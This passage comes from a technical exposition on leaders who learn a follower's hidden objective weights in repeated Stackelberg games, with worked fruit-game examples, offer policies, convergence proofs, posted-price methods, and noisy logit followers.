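If the client plays "rely", a contractor whose weight on money is exactly 0.6 is indifferent between delivering and delaying. Suppose the true weight is 0.599 and the client's estimate is 0.601. The client predicts "deliver", so it plays "rely". The contractor gets 0.599 from delivering and 0.6015 from delaying, so it delays. The round adds 0.0025 to the client's prediction regret, but the client earns 0 instead of the 0.5 it could have had from insurance, a loss 200 times as large. If the true weight and the estimate were both ten times closer to 0.6, the prediction regret would fall to 0.00025 and the client would still lose 0.5.

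The reverse can happen too. A client who insures gets 0.5 whatever the contractor does, so a bad prediction there would cost it nothing.

Over many rounds, prediction regret can stay small while the leader's regret grows without limit. Suppose the leader in the fruit game never stops its binary search for the banana weight, and each time predicts that the follower will accept. If the true weight is 0.8, the follower accepts two offers, refuses the next two, and repeats this pattern forever. Each refused offer falls short of the follower's threshold by less than the one before, and the total prediction regret never reaches 0.09. But the leader loses 1.3 with every refusal, which adds up to 26 over 40 rounds and 260 over 400.

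Sakaue draws the same contrast for a seller learning what a buyer will pay. A price just above the buyer's valuation is a very good estimate of it, but the seller loses the sale.

The leader's losses from wrong predictions are limited if near-ties never occur. If the follower's best reply always beats every other reply by at least 0.1, each wrong prediction adds at least 0.1 to the prediction regret. Gupta and colleagues' limit on that regret is 22 for three objectives, so the leader could make at most about 220 wrong predictions in total. A result by Akira Kitaoka, which Sakaue cites in the September paper, guarantees finitely many mistakes for weights in the simplex when payoffs are whole numbers within a fixed range and the best reply is always unique.

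A fixed game without offers also has a smallest gap of this kind, unless the follower is exactly indifferent somewhere, because it contains only finitely many pairs of replies. The leader doesn't know how large that gap is. With offers, there is no smallest gap, because the leader can make the gap as small as it likes. It has good reason to do so, since the smallest offer the follower will accept leaves the follower indifferent.

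## Choosing offers while still learning

A leader that wants to give away as little as possible has to make offers the follower is close to refusing. In the fruit game, offering 0.1 bananas too many lowers the leader's payoff by 0.04, while a refusal lowers it by about 1.3. Whether a smaller offer is worth the risk depends on how likely the follower is to refuse it and how many rounds the leader has left to benefit from the saving.

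### The best offer when the leader knows the weights

If the leader knew w, it would choose the action l, reply f and offer c that

maximise w^L·(X^L(l, f) − c)

subject to w·(X^F(l, f) + c) ≥ w·X^F(l, BR(l)).

X^L and X^F are the two players' payoff vectors, and BR(l) is the follower's best response to l without an offer. The inequality is the incentive constraint, which requires f with the offer to be worth at least as much to the follower as BR(l). The looser budget rule adds c_d ≥ 0 for every objective d, and the stricter rule also requires c_d ≤ X^L_d(l, f).

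For a given pair of l and f, this is a linear program, so the leader can solve it for every pair and keep the best solution. The leader has to make up a shortfall of w·s, where s is again the best response's payoff vector minus the alternative's. Each unit of objective d that the leader gives up is worth w_d to the follower and w^L_d to the leader, so the leader loses w^L_d/w_d of its own utility for each unit of utility the follower gains. In the fruit game, this ratio is 0.5 for bananas and 3 for apples. To make up the shortfall of 0.32, the leader loses 0.16 if it gives only bananas, 0.96 if it gives only apples, and an amount in between if it gives a mixture. This is why Srisawad and colleagues could prove that, without a cap, some best offer uses only one objective.

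Under the stricter rule, the leader may run out of the objective that loses it the least per unit of shortfall covered. It then gives all it has of that objective and moves on to the one with the next smallest loss, so at most one objective is partly used. Suppose "bold" and "help" brought the leader 0.3 bananas and 3 apples. Giving all 0.3 bananas would cover 0.24 of the shortfall, and giving 0.4 apples would cover the remaining 0.08, for a total loss of 0.36 to the leader.

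A leader that doesn't know the weights may have reason to mix objectives even without a cap, because a mixture can satisfy followers with very different priorities. The safe offer is a mixture that satisfies every possible follower.

### Looking one round ahead or to the end of the game

Srisawad and colleagues propose two policies for a leader that is still learning. Let p be the estimated probability that the follower accepts an offer, and let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one. The leader gets u_new if the follower accepts and u_refused if the follower refuses and plays its best response instead. The best deal the leader already knows it can get is worth u_best per round.

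The expected-utility policy (EU) picks the offer with the highest value of

EU = p·u_new + (1 − p)·u_refused.

This would be the right calculation if the game ended after the current round. The long-term policy (longEU) instead uses

longEU = p·n·u_new + (1 − p)·[u_refused + (n − 1)·u_best].

It assumes that the leader will repeat an accepted offer in every remaining round, and that after a refusal it will return to its best known deal and never experiment again. Subtracting n·u_best, the value of not experimenting at all, gives a simple test. A longEU leader tries a new offer if

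p·n·(u_new − u_best) > (1 − p)·(u_best − u_refused).

The left side is the expected saving over the rest of the game, and the right side is the expected loss from a refusal. The test for EU is the same with n = 1.

Suppose the leader in the fruit game plays "bold", the follower has accepted 0.443 bananas, and 38 rounds remain. The leader knows that w₁ is at least 0.767, so an offer of 0.35 bananas has a 68% chance of acceptance. If accepted, it would save the leader 0.037 per round, so the expected saving over all 38 rounds is 0.96. A refusal would lose the leader 1.28 in one round, and its 32% chance makes the expected loss 0.41. A longEU leader makes the offer because the expected saving exceeds the expected loss, and it would do so with as few as 17 rounds left. An EU leader considers only the current round, where the expected saving is 0.025, so it keeps offering 0.443.

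Both policies undervalue information. The leader can learn from a refusal which smaller offers to avoid, but longEU assigns no value to this. It also ignores what the leader can learn about one action from an offer made with another. The follower's payoffs are the same under "cautious" and "bold", so the leader could learn about "bold" by testing an offer of about 0.4 bananas with "cautious". Compared with the best possible 1.4, it would lose about 0.2 if the follower accepted and 0.4 if it refused. Testing the same offer with "bold" would lose almost nothing if the follower accepted but 1.3 if it refused. Once a longEU leader has a good deal with "bold", it has no reason to test offers with "cautious", because it assumes it would have to keep playing "cautious" after an acceptance.

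### Where the probability of acceptance comes from

Both policies need a value for p. The leader can set it to the share of the feasible region in which the follower would accept the offer, which lets it weigh every possible offer by its cost and chance of success. The quicker methods instead pick one set of weights from the region, either at random or at the centroid. For each pair of actions, the leader then considers only the cheapest offer that a follower with those weights would accept, and it sets p to 0.5 for all of these offers.

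The 50% assumption can make a leader refuse an obviously good deal. For an EU leader in the fruit game, "bold" with an offer is never worth more than (1.48 + 0.1)/2 = 0.79 under this assumption, since even the most favourable follower needs 0.2 bananas. Playing "cautious" without an offer is worth 1, so the leader never plays "bold", even if the follower has already accepted the same offer under "cautious" and would certainly accept it again.

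With longEU and the centroid, the leader starts a 40-round game by following the earlier binary search, until the follower refuses 0.314 bananas in the third round. The next midpoint offer would be 0.385. With p set to a half, the leader should make that offer only if the total saving exceeds the loss from one refusal. The saving is 1.21 and the loss is 1.27, so the leader goes back to offering 0.467.

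Srisawad and colleagues noticed that a leader using the centroid can get stuck this way, because the centroid doesn't move until the follower gives new information. When that happens, their algorithm draws random weights until one leads to an offer worth trying. That doesn't help in this example, because only offers below about 0.38 bananas pass the test, and this follower refuses all of them.

### The offer in an endless game

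As n grows, the loss from a single refusal becomes negligible next to the savings. The leader then just maximises

p·(u_new − u_best),

the probability of acceptance times the improvement. Srisawad and colleagues call this longEU⁺ and compare it to expected improvement, a standard rule for choosing the next experiment when experiments are expensive.

With two objectives, the best offer under this rule has a simple formula. Suppose the leader makes its offers in the first objective. Let c_min be the smallest offer that any follower in the feasible region would accept, and c_max the offer that would leave the leader no better off than its best known deal. If accepted, an offer c improves on that deal for the leader by an amount proportional to c_max − c. A follower is indifferent to the offer if its first weight is s₂/(α + c), where α = s₂ − s₁. In the fruit game, s = (0.2, 0.8) and α = 0.6,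 so this weight is 0.8/(0.6 + c), as before.

If all remaining weights are equally likely, the probability of acceptance is proportional to the distance between this weight and the largest one in the region, which is s₂/(α + c_min). That distance is in turn proportional to (c − c_min)/(α + c), so the leader maximises

(c_max − c)(c − c_min)/(α + c).

Write z for α + c, A for α + c_min and B for α + c_max. The expression becomes (B − z)(z − A)/z, which multiplies out to A + B − z − AB/z. Its slope is AB/z² − 1, which is zero when z = √(AB). The offer is therefore

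c = −α + √((α + c_min)(α + c_max)).

In the fruit game, c_min starts at 0.2, since a follower that cares only about bananas would accept that much. The leader can earn 1 without an offer, so c_max starts at 1.4. Each accepted offer becomes the new c_max, and each refused offer becomes the new c_min.

| Round | c_min | c_max | Offer | Estimated chance of acceptance | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
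| 1 | 0.200 | 1.400 | 0.665 | 37% | accepts |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.665 | 0.406 | 56% | accepts |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.406 | 0.297 | 53% | refuses |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.406 | 0.350 | 51% | refuses |

The leader could also offer apples, but in the first round the best apple offer is worth less than a tenth as much as the best banana offer. After the follower accepts 0.665 bananas, the leader knows that it cannot gain from any apple deal.

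### Whether the offers converge

Srisawad and colleagues' two convergence theorems concern this endless game. Both assume known best responses, positive weights, uncapped offers and at least one offer worth making. One covers two objectives and the full feasible region, and the other covers any number of objectives and a single chosen set of weights.

The two-objective proof uses the formula above and the fact that a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, which places the offer below the midpoint between c_min and c_max. An acceptance therefore removes more than half of the interval. A refusal removes less than half, so for refusals it helps to look at the ratio of α + c_max to α + c_min. Because α plus the offer is the geometric mean of these two quantities, either answer replaces the ratio with its square root. The ratio therefore approaches 1, and the interval shrinks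 to a point, whatever the follower does. In the fruit game, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.58, 1.26, 1.12 and 1.06, and after ten answers it is 1.0009.

The printed formula has a sign error when the alternative is already better than the best response in the second objective. Suppose the best response has payoffs (1, 0) and the alternative has payoffs (0, 1), so α is −2. The follower's choice shows that w₁ is at least 0.5, and no follower needs more than 1 banana to switch. If c_max is 0.8, the formula gives an offer of 3.55 bananas. The correct solution uses the negative square root and gives 0.45. This offer is above the midpoint of 0.4, so the comparison of averages gives the opposite result, but the ratio argument still holds.

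When there are several pairs of actions, the leader could keep testing the wrong one. The longEU⁺ rule prevents this when there are two objectives. As long as the best pair has an offer worth some fixed amount, the leader must choose an offer worth at least that much. If the follower accepts, the leader's best known deal improves by at least that amount, which can happen only a limited number of times. If the follower refuses, the leader can rule out at least a certain share of the remaining weights. Eventually, the remaining weights are so similar that the leader can make a near-optimal offer that a follower with any of them would accept. The two-objective theorem therefore holds once the sign is corrected.

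The proof of the other theorem is less complete. It relies on the claim that a randomly drawn set of weights always has a non-zero probability of producing any given new offer, so the interval keeps shrinking. With continuous weights, the probability of any exact offer is zero, though the probability of an offer in a given range can be positive. Even a positive probability in every round doesn't guarantee that such an offer will occur if the probability falls too quickly. For example, an event with chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on in successive rounds has a 58% probability of never happening. The result is plausible because each refusal removes weights that would have led to offers the follower refuses, which makes acceptance more likely next time, but the proof doesn't include this step. The proof also relies on random draws, so it covers the centroid method only when the leader has fallen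 back on drawing weights at random.

Even a complete proof would not show that the leader earns much. The theorems are about a leader that never stops experimenting, and its offers can approach 0.4 bananas from below. After the four rounds in the table, the longEU⁺ leader offers 0.378, 0.392 and 0.399, and the follower refuses all three. The leader's regret over these seven rounds is 6.6, but it would have been 2.8 if the leader had never made an offer. The refusals never stop entirely, and the leader loses about 1.3 with each one.

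### Posted prices

Sellers face the same imbalance, because pricing an item slightly below what a buyer would pay loses only the difference, while pricing it slightly above loses the sale. For a buyer who values the item at v, Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) define this loss in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* as v − price if the buyer accepts and v if the buyer refuses. A leader that always plays "bold" and pays in bananas is in the same position. Its "price" is how far its offer falls below 1.4 bananas, so the price is too high when the offer is too small.

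Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton studied this problem in 2003. According to the citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, they started the study of how sellers can learn from posted prices. In one of their three settings, all buyers have the same valuation, so the seller's position is like that of a leader facing a fixed follower.

A natural method is to run a binary search until the valuation is known to within 1/T and then charge the lowest price in the remaining interval. The search takes about log₂T rounds, and the seller may lose a sale in many of them. Kleinberg and Leighton reduced the total loss to the order of log log T, which they proved is the best possible. Paes Leme and Schneider explain their method roughly as follows:

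1. The seller keeps an interval of length Δ that contains the buyer's valuation, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It charges the lowest price in the interval plus about Δ².
3. If the buyer accepts, the bottom of the interval rises to that price, and the seller tries a slightly higher one.
4. If the buyer refuses, the interval shrinks from length Δ to about Δ², and the seller continues in much smaller steps.
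5. Once Δ is 1/T or less, the seller charges the lowest price in the interval for the rest of the game.

The method works because each refusal, though it loses a sale, makes the estimate much more precise. If Δ is 1/16, the next refusal reduces it to 1/256, and the one after that to 1/65,536. Δ reaches 1/T after only about log₂log₂T such reductions. Between refusals, the seller loses at most Δ on each sale, and about 1/Δ sales cover the whole interval, so the total loss from sales at each value of Δ is at most about 1. With a million rounds, the seller loses at most five sales to refusals. A binary search for the fruit follower's weight would take 20 steps, and the follower would refuse ten of them.

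*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that the result assumes the buyer does not exploit the seller's behaviour, much as the basic game assumes a short-sighted follower.

The approach also works when the hidden quantity is a set of weights. Suppose the leader always pays in objective d. The smallest payment the follower will accept is then (w/w_d)·s, where w is the follower's hidden weights and s is the known payoff differences. This is contextual pricing, the problem facing Lobel and colleagues' seller of products with many features. In *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions*, Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider (2020) give a method whose total loss is at most on the order of d log log T + d log d for d features, even if an opponent chooses the products. No method can do better than order d log log T. Their method sets prices low enough that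 a refusal rules out almost all of the remaining possibilities.

The bound assumes that the hidden weights have a known maximum size, which fails here if w_d can be close to zero. It also takes the product as given, whereas here the leader chooses which reply to pay for, so it can start with a bad choice and never learn that another reply would have been better. But the leader can also keep using one reply and one objective for as long as it likes, which leaves it only a single number to learn.

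### Learning to pay for behaviour

In economics, a principal is a player who pays another player, the agent, to act. Recent work on principals that learn from experience suggests that the leader in the basic game is in an unusually favourable position.

The leader sees exactly what the follower did, whereas the principal in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) sees only an outcome, such as whether a project succeeded. The agent chooses whether to make an effort, which has a fixed hidden cost. The principal has to repeat each payment many times to work out how the agent is responding, and its regret grows in proportion to √T. With a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while log₂log₂T is about 4. The principal estimates the cost with a noisy version of binary search, then settles on a payment with a safety margin.

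*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) allows more outcomes and different agents. The lowest achievable regret is on the order of T^(m/(m+1)) for m outcomes, so each additional outcome that the principal can pay for makes regret grow faster with T, from T^(2/3) with two outcomes to T^(3/4) with three. By contrast, when a leader sees the follower's replies, extra objectives mainly multiply the loss instead of making it grow faster with T.

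The leader can also make an offer that applies only if the follower chooses a specific reply. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*, study a principal that must pay the same share of its reward whatever the agent does. The agent's costs depend on hidden weights, and the available actions change from round to round. With two actions, the problem is contextual pricing, and regret can grow as slowly as log log T. With three, regret grows at least as fast as T^(1/4) in the worst case. The third action can be so attractive that the agent chooses it under almost any payment, so the principal never learns how the agent ranks the other two. Feng and colleagues note that the log log T rate returns if the principal can set a separate payment for each action.

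A fixed follower also makes it safe to offer slightly too much, but this can fail when the follower changes between rounds. Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, give an example with two types of agent that the principal can't tell apart when they arrive. The principal earns the most by paying one exact amount, between 0.70 and 0.71, for a certain action. If it pays any less, the first type refuses, and if it pays any more, the second type switches away from an action that was more profitable for the principal. The exact amount earns at least 0.416 per round on average, and any other payment for that action earns at most 0.3. Since the principal can't find one exact number among infinitely many, its regret grows in proportion to T. The paper also shows that regret can grow more slowly if the principal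 already knows how each type responds, or if small changes in payment cause only small changes in behaviour.

When an agent can adjust its action continuously, a slightly low payment does much less harm. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, consider examples such as electricity users who change their consumption in response to prices. The planner knows the form of the users' costs but not the parameters. It alternates between payments that reveal information and payments that are best under its current estimate. Its estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, even when it observes the users' responses with noise. The planner's cost varies smoothly with the users' behaviour, so a small error in the estimate raises that cost only slightly, whereas in the fruit game an error of the same size can turn an acceptance into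 a refusal.

Learning is possible even from agents that don't yet know how to play well. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study a mediator that learns several players' utilities by paying them while they are still learning to play. The mediator repeatedly halves the range of possible utility differences, much as the fruit leader halves a range of weights. But a learning player doesn't always choose its best action, so the mediator has to watch it for many rounds. Learning the differences to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, instead of the log(1/ε) that would be enough with a follower that always chose its best action. The mediator can then steer the players towards its preferred equilibrium with average payments that shrink to zero.

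### How the policies performed in simulations

Srisawad and colleagues tested their policies on random games with every payoff between 0 and 1. They ran 10,000 games with two objectives and 1,000 with three, and measured the average total regret for games of different lengths. The leader knew each game's length in advance.

The longEU policy with the full feasible region had the lowest regret at every length, including the shortest. Among the other longEU methods, the centroid did better than random weights. EU did worse than longEU with either the full region or the centroid, and the gap grew with the number of actions. In two-objective games with ten actions per player, EU did much worse because it rarely experiments and so is more likely to settle for the wrong pair of actions. The two budget rules gave nearly the same results, and the pattern was similar in games with ten objectives.

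In most of these games, no offer could help the leader. Part of longEU's advantage came from these games, because some EU leaders never stopped paying the follower to choose what was already its best response. The comparison included only the authors' own policies and a leader that never made offers, so it doesn't show how longEU would do against a pricing method like Kleinberg and Leighton's.

The fruit game is one of two that Srisawad and colleagues designed to show how the policies differ. Over 40 rounds, EU with the full region had the lowest regret. The reason follows from the formulas. An EU leader starts with "cautious", where it loses little if refused, and offers 0.495 bananas. The follower accepts, so the leader makes the same offer with "bold" in every later round and is never refused. A longEU leader starts with "bold" and offers 0.683 bananas, then 0.443, then 0.350, which the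 follower refuses. It soon settles on 0.433. The smaller offer leaves it about 0.025 per round better off than EU, which over 37 rounds doesn't make up for the refusal.

The table below shows each rule's total regret in the fruit game. The rule in the last row adapts Kleinberg and Leighton's method by lowering the offer from 1.4 bananas, first in steps of 0.3 and then in smaller ones.

| Leader's method | 40 rounds | 400 rounds |
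|---|---|---|
| No offers | 16.0 | 160.0 |
| EU, full region | 1.7 | 15.5 |
| longEU, full region | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Kleinberg and Leighton's steps | 3.1 | 4.4 |

With 400 rounds, a longEU leader tolerates four refusals to lower its offer to 0.403 bananas. The pricing method gets only three refusals and ends even closer to 0.4. In the shorter game, the pricing method gets two refusals, one more than longEU, and there are too few rounds for its extra precision to make up for the additional refusal.

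In the other designed game, the leader can get a good deal without learning anything. The follower gets (1, 1) from its best response and (0.5, 0.5) from the response the leader wants. A safe offer of 0.5 units of each objective earns the leader 1.5 per round, and the best offer, 0.625 units of the first objective alone, earns it 1.625. Only the EU leader with the full region settled for the safe offer, giving up 0.125 per round, or 5 over the 40-round game. The longEU leader with the full region did best.

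The earlier finding that a leader loses little by wrongly assuming linear utility comes from 1,000 games with two objectives and two actions per player, in which both players had Cobb–Douglas utility. The two models can rank outcomes differently because Cobb–Douglas utility penalises an outcome that is very poor in one objective. A Cobb–Douglas follower with equal weights prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9), while a linear follower with the same weights prefers (0.1, 0.9). The test was easy because the leader had only one unknown weight to fit. With more objectives or more unequal payoffs, the two models' rankings would differ more often, and when an offer is near the follower's threshold, even a small difference between the models can lead to a refusal.

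## Followers who choose with errors

Every cut so far relies on the follower never choosing by mistake. In the binary search for the banana weight, the second offer was 0.467 bananas, which the follower should accept. If it refuses by mistake, the leader concludes that w₁ is below 0.75 and discards the true value of 0.8. The rest of the search uses larger offers, which the follower accepts, so the estimate climbs towards 0.75 and the offer settles just above 0.467. The leader sees nothing that contradicts this estimate, so it gives away about 0.07 bananas too many in every later round.

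A mistaken acceptance is easier to notice. If the follower accepts 0.314 bananas in the third round, the leader believes the follower will always accept this offer. When the leader repeats it and the follower refuses, no weights fit both answers, so the feasible region is empty. Srisawad and colleagues give no rule for this case.

### A follower who usually picks the better action

The usual model of such a follower is the logit response, also called quantal response. The follower picks action f, which gives it utility u_f, with probability

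exp(λu_f) / Σ_g exp(λu_g),

where the sum runs over all its actions. If λ is 0, the follower picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact best response. Wu and colleagues note that a follower would behave this way if it perceived each utility with a random error of a particular shape and then chose the highest. With utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1, they cite experiments on people that put λ at 7.6, and others that put it between 4 and 16. The examples below use λ = 8.

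With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. The probability of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ w·(x − y))),

which depends only on how much better x is. In the fruit game, the follower takes "help" without any offer 7% of the time. It accepts 0.314 bananas 37% of the time, 0.4 bananas 50%, 0.467 bananas 61% and 1 banana 98%. The chance that it answers all of the first four questions in the binary search correctly is only about 20%.

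Errors also change what the leader should offer. An exact follower accepts 0.4 bananas, but this error-prone follower refuses them half the time, so "bold" with that offer earns the leader 0.75 per round on average. The leader does best by offering about 0.84 bananas, which the follower accepts 94% of the time, for an average of 1.16 per round.

### Weighing the evidence instead of cutting

A leader that expects errors can lower the probability of weights that fit a choice badly without ruling them out. Suppose it starts with five equally likely values of w₁, offers 0.467 bananas, and sees the follower refuse. It multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that a follower with that weight would refuse, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The last column shows what happens if the leader repeats the offer and the follower accepts.

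| Weight on bananas | At the start | Chance of refusing | After the refusal | After a later acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 89% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 78% | 27% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 61% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 39% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 22% | 8% | 19% |

The mistaken refusal lowers the probability of the true weight from 20% to 14%, and the next answer raises it above 20%. With exact cuts, the two answers would have left no possible weights. Here they are evidence that the follower is nearly indifferent at 0.467 bananas, so its weight is close to 0.75.

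A leader that wants a single estimate can choose the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If the follower chose xᵢ over yᵢ in comparison i, these weights maximise the log-likelihood,

−Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−λ w·(xᵢ − yᵢ))).

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* that the log-likelihood is concave when the follower's cost is linear in the unknown parameters. An algorithm that keeps increasing the likelihood therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate easy to compute.

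### Estimating λ along with the weights

The model contains λ and w only as a product. A follower with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 8 has the same choice probabilities as one with raw weights of 6.4 and 1.6 and λ = 1. If the weights could have any scale, no amount of data would distinguish these two followers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), a paper on how AI systems learn from people's rankings, avoids the problem by fixing the equivalent of λ at 1.

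The leader can first estimate the product λw. Because the weights sum to 1, the entries of λw sum to λ, and dividing λw by that sum gives w. Suppose the leader repeats two offers many times, and the follower accepts 0.4 bananas half the time and 0.8 bananas 93% of the time.

1. The logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to refusals, called the log-odds, is 0 for the smaller offer and 2.56 for the larger.
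2. The extra 0.4 bananas raised the log-odds by 2.56, so each banana adds 6.4. This is λw₁.
3. A follower who accepts the smaller offer gains 0.2 bananas and loses 0.8 apples. Since the log-odds are 0, these balance, and 0.2 × 6.4 = 0.8 × λw₂. This makes λw₂ equal to 1.6.
4. The two numbers sum to 8, which is λ, and dividing by 8 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The acceptance rate for one offer is usually not enough to identify the follower's weights when λ is unknown. For example, a 93% acceptance rate for 0.8 bananas also fits a follower with w₁ = 0.7 and λ = 14.2. In general, the leader needs D comparisons with linearly independent payoff differences. With two objectives, however, a single offer that the follower accepts exactly half the time gives the weights directly, because the follower is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it whatever λ is.

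### Why the parameters need limits

Suppose the follower has accepted 0.5 bananas once and refused 0.3 bananas once. If w₁ is 0.8, the option it chose was better than the alternative by 0.08 each time. The model gives each choice a probability of 65% if λ is 8 and 99.8% if λ is 80. The fit keeps improving as λ grows, so there is no best estimate. Setting an upper limit on λ guarantees that the likelihood has a maximum, because the possible values of λw then form a compact set.

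The limit also keeps the curvature of the log-likelihood away from zero. Curvature measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from its best value. If z is λ times the utility gap between two options, a comparison between them contributes curvature in proportion to

1 / (2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.0066 when z is 5, and 0.000045 when z is 10. When the follower is almost certain to choose one option, seeing it make that choice barely helps the leader tell one estimate from another.

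Let M be the largest value of z that the limits allow, and let γ be the expression above at z = M. Zhu and colleagues prove that after n comparisons, the error in λw is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most on the order of

(1/γ) √((D + log(1/δ))/n).

The bound is very conservative because it assumes every comparison is as one-sided as the limits allow. With payoffs between 0 and 1, M equals the limit on λ. If that limit rises from 1 to 8, the bound requires over 5,000 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy in w.

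Ge and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of noise. If F(z) is the probability that the follower chooses an option that is better by z, they require F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) to stay above some positive constant. For the logit model, this quantity is F³(1 − F), which approaches zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity. The condition therefore holds only because the payoffs and weights are bounded, which keeps z bounded too.

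Both results measure the error by how well the estimate reproduces the utility gaps in the pairs already compared, so the estimate can be far off in a direction that the comparisons never tested. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which a learner that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. A learner that judges each action by its lowest plausible value avoids this, and its loss shrinks as 1/√n. A leader could likewise judge an untested offer by the lowest plausible chance that the follower accepts it.

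### Near-ties and repeated questions

When two options are nearly tied, the follower's choice is close to a coin toss. The follower should accept 0.41 bananas, but it does so only 51.6% of the time. The leader would have to repeat this offer about 2,600 times to have a 95% chance that most of the answers are correct. About 60 repeats are enough for an offer of 0.467 bananas, and a single answer is enough for an offer of 1 banana.

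Errors in the follower's choices can make learning to predict them extremely slow. Without errors, the number of random comparisons needed to predict all but a share ε of choices grows in proportion to 1/ε. Ge and colleagues prove that with logit errors, or any other noise that varies smoothly around a tie, it can grow exponentially in 1/ε. In their proof, the learner always sees the same two options, which are so nearly tied that the follower picks the better one with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−1/ε). The learner then needs at least on the order of e^(1/ε) comparisons, which is about 22,000 for ε = 0.1 and 490 million for ε = 0.05.

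The obstacle disappears if near-ties are rare enough. Ge and colleagues show that the number of comparisons is again manageable when the payoff vectors are spread out smoothly and the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model or a similar model with bell-shaped errors.

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can also turn near-ties to its advantage. Ge and colleagues adapt their binary search by asking each question many times:

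1. If one answer has a clear majority, the learner trusts it and halves the range as before.
2. If the answers are split almost evenly, the true weights must lie close to the boundary being tested. The learner records that boundary and moves on to the next direction.

The number of repeats per question grows in proportion to D/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. With two objectives, λ = 8, ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof gives about 49,000 repeats of each of seven questions, whereas a follower who made no errors would need to answer each question only once.

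### What error rates reveal

A follower's errors also reveal information about its weights that an exact follower's choices do not. In the fruit game without offers, an exact follower always plays "keep", but the logit follower plays "help" 7.2% of the time. The log-odds in favour of "keep" are 2.56, so a leader that knows λ is 8 can infer a utility gap of 2.56/8 = 0.32. Only a follower with w₁ = 0.8 has that gap. The leader can therefore recover the weights from comparisons in which one option is better in every objective, which is impossible with an exact follower.

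Wu and colleagues use this idea to recover a follower's whole payoff table. Their method, called PURE, has three steps:

1. The leader plays each of its m actions many times, without randomising.
2. For each action, it records how often the follower gives each of its n replies.
3. It converts the frequencies into utility gaps by taking logarithms and dividing by λ.

To recover the payoffs with an average error of ε/λ, the method needs on the order of

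m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

observations, where ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest reply. The payoffs are recovered up to a constant for each leader action, which doesn't affect the follower's choices. Against an exact follower, the same task can take exponentially many observations, because some replies may appear only in tiny regions of the leader's strategies. A logit follower occasionally gives every reply to every action.

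The extra information can matter a lot to the leader. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the follower's payoff is 1 from one reply and 0.9 from the other, whatever the leader does.

| Leader plays | Leader gets if the follower picks the better reply | Leader gets if it picks the worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| first action | 0.9 | 100 |
| second action | 1.1 | −99 |

The leader's second action is best against an exact follower, which always picks its better reply. But a logit follower with λ = 8 picks the worse reply 31% of the time, so against it the leader earns about 32 on average with the first action and loses about 30 with the second.

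The advantage fades as the follower becomes more exact, because ρ falls exponentially. With a gap of 0.32, the follower errs 7% of the time if λ is 8, 0.6% if it is 16 and about once in 28,000 rounds if it is 32. A very erratic follower also reveals little, because it chooses each reply almost equally often whatever the gap. The information in one choice about a gap g is λ²p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. It peaks when λg is about 2.4 and the error rate is about 8%.

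Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. The researchers used randomly generated games because they could not get the data on human players. The estimates converged more slowly when λ was small, and they varied more in the early rounds when λ was large. Convergence was also slower when the follower's best reply beat the others by a wider margin. At a fixed number of observations, the error grew almost linearly with the number of leader actions. A variant called PURE-Exp replaces any leader action that always draws the same reply with a partly random strategy. The variant helped with more exact followers, but its performance also declined as λ rose further. Some of the experiments used ten million observations per game, far more than most leaders could collect.

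The method also depends on knowing λ, which Wu and colleagues take from earlier experiments. If the leader in the fruit game sees a 7.2% error rate and assumes λ is 7.6, it estimates w₁ as 0.77. If it assumes 4, it gets 0.27, and if it assumes 16, no weights in the simplex fit. When the whole payoff table is unknown, the leader can't correct a wrong value of λ, because doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every payoff. When the payoff vectors are known and the weights sum to 1, it can estimate λ by varying its offers.

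### Choosing offers that teach the most

Against an exact follower, the most informative offer splits the remaining weights evenly. Against a noisy one, Chen and colleagues choose the leader's action by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's replies respond to a small change in the unknown parameters. For an offer of c bananas in the fruit game, the information about w₁ is

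λ²(0.6 + c)² p(1 − p),

where p is now the probability that the follower accepts. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the follower is indifferent, and (0.6 + c)² favours larger offers because the banana weight then has more effect on the choice. The best offer is about 0.49 bananas, which gives about 11 times as much information per round as making no offer.

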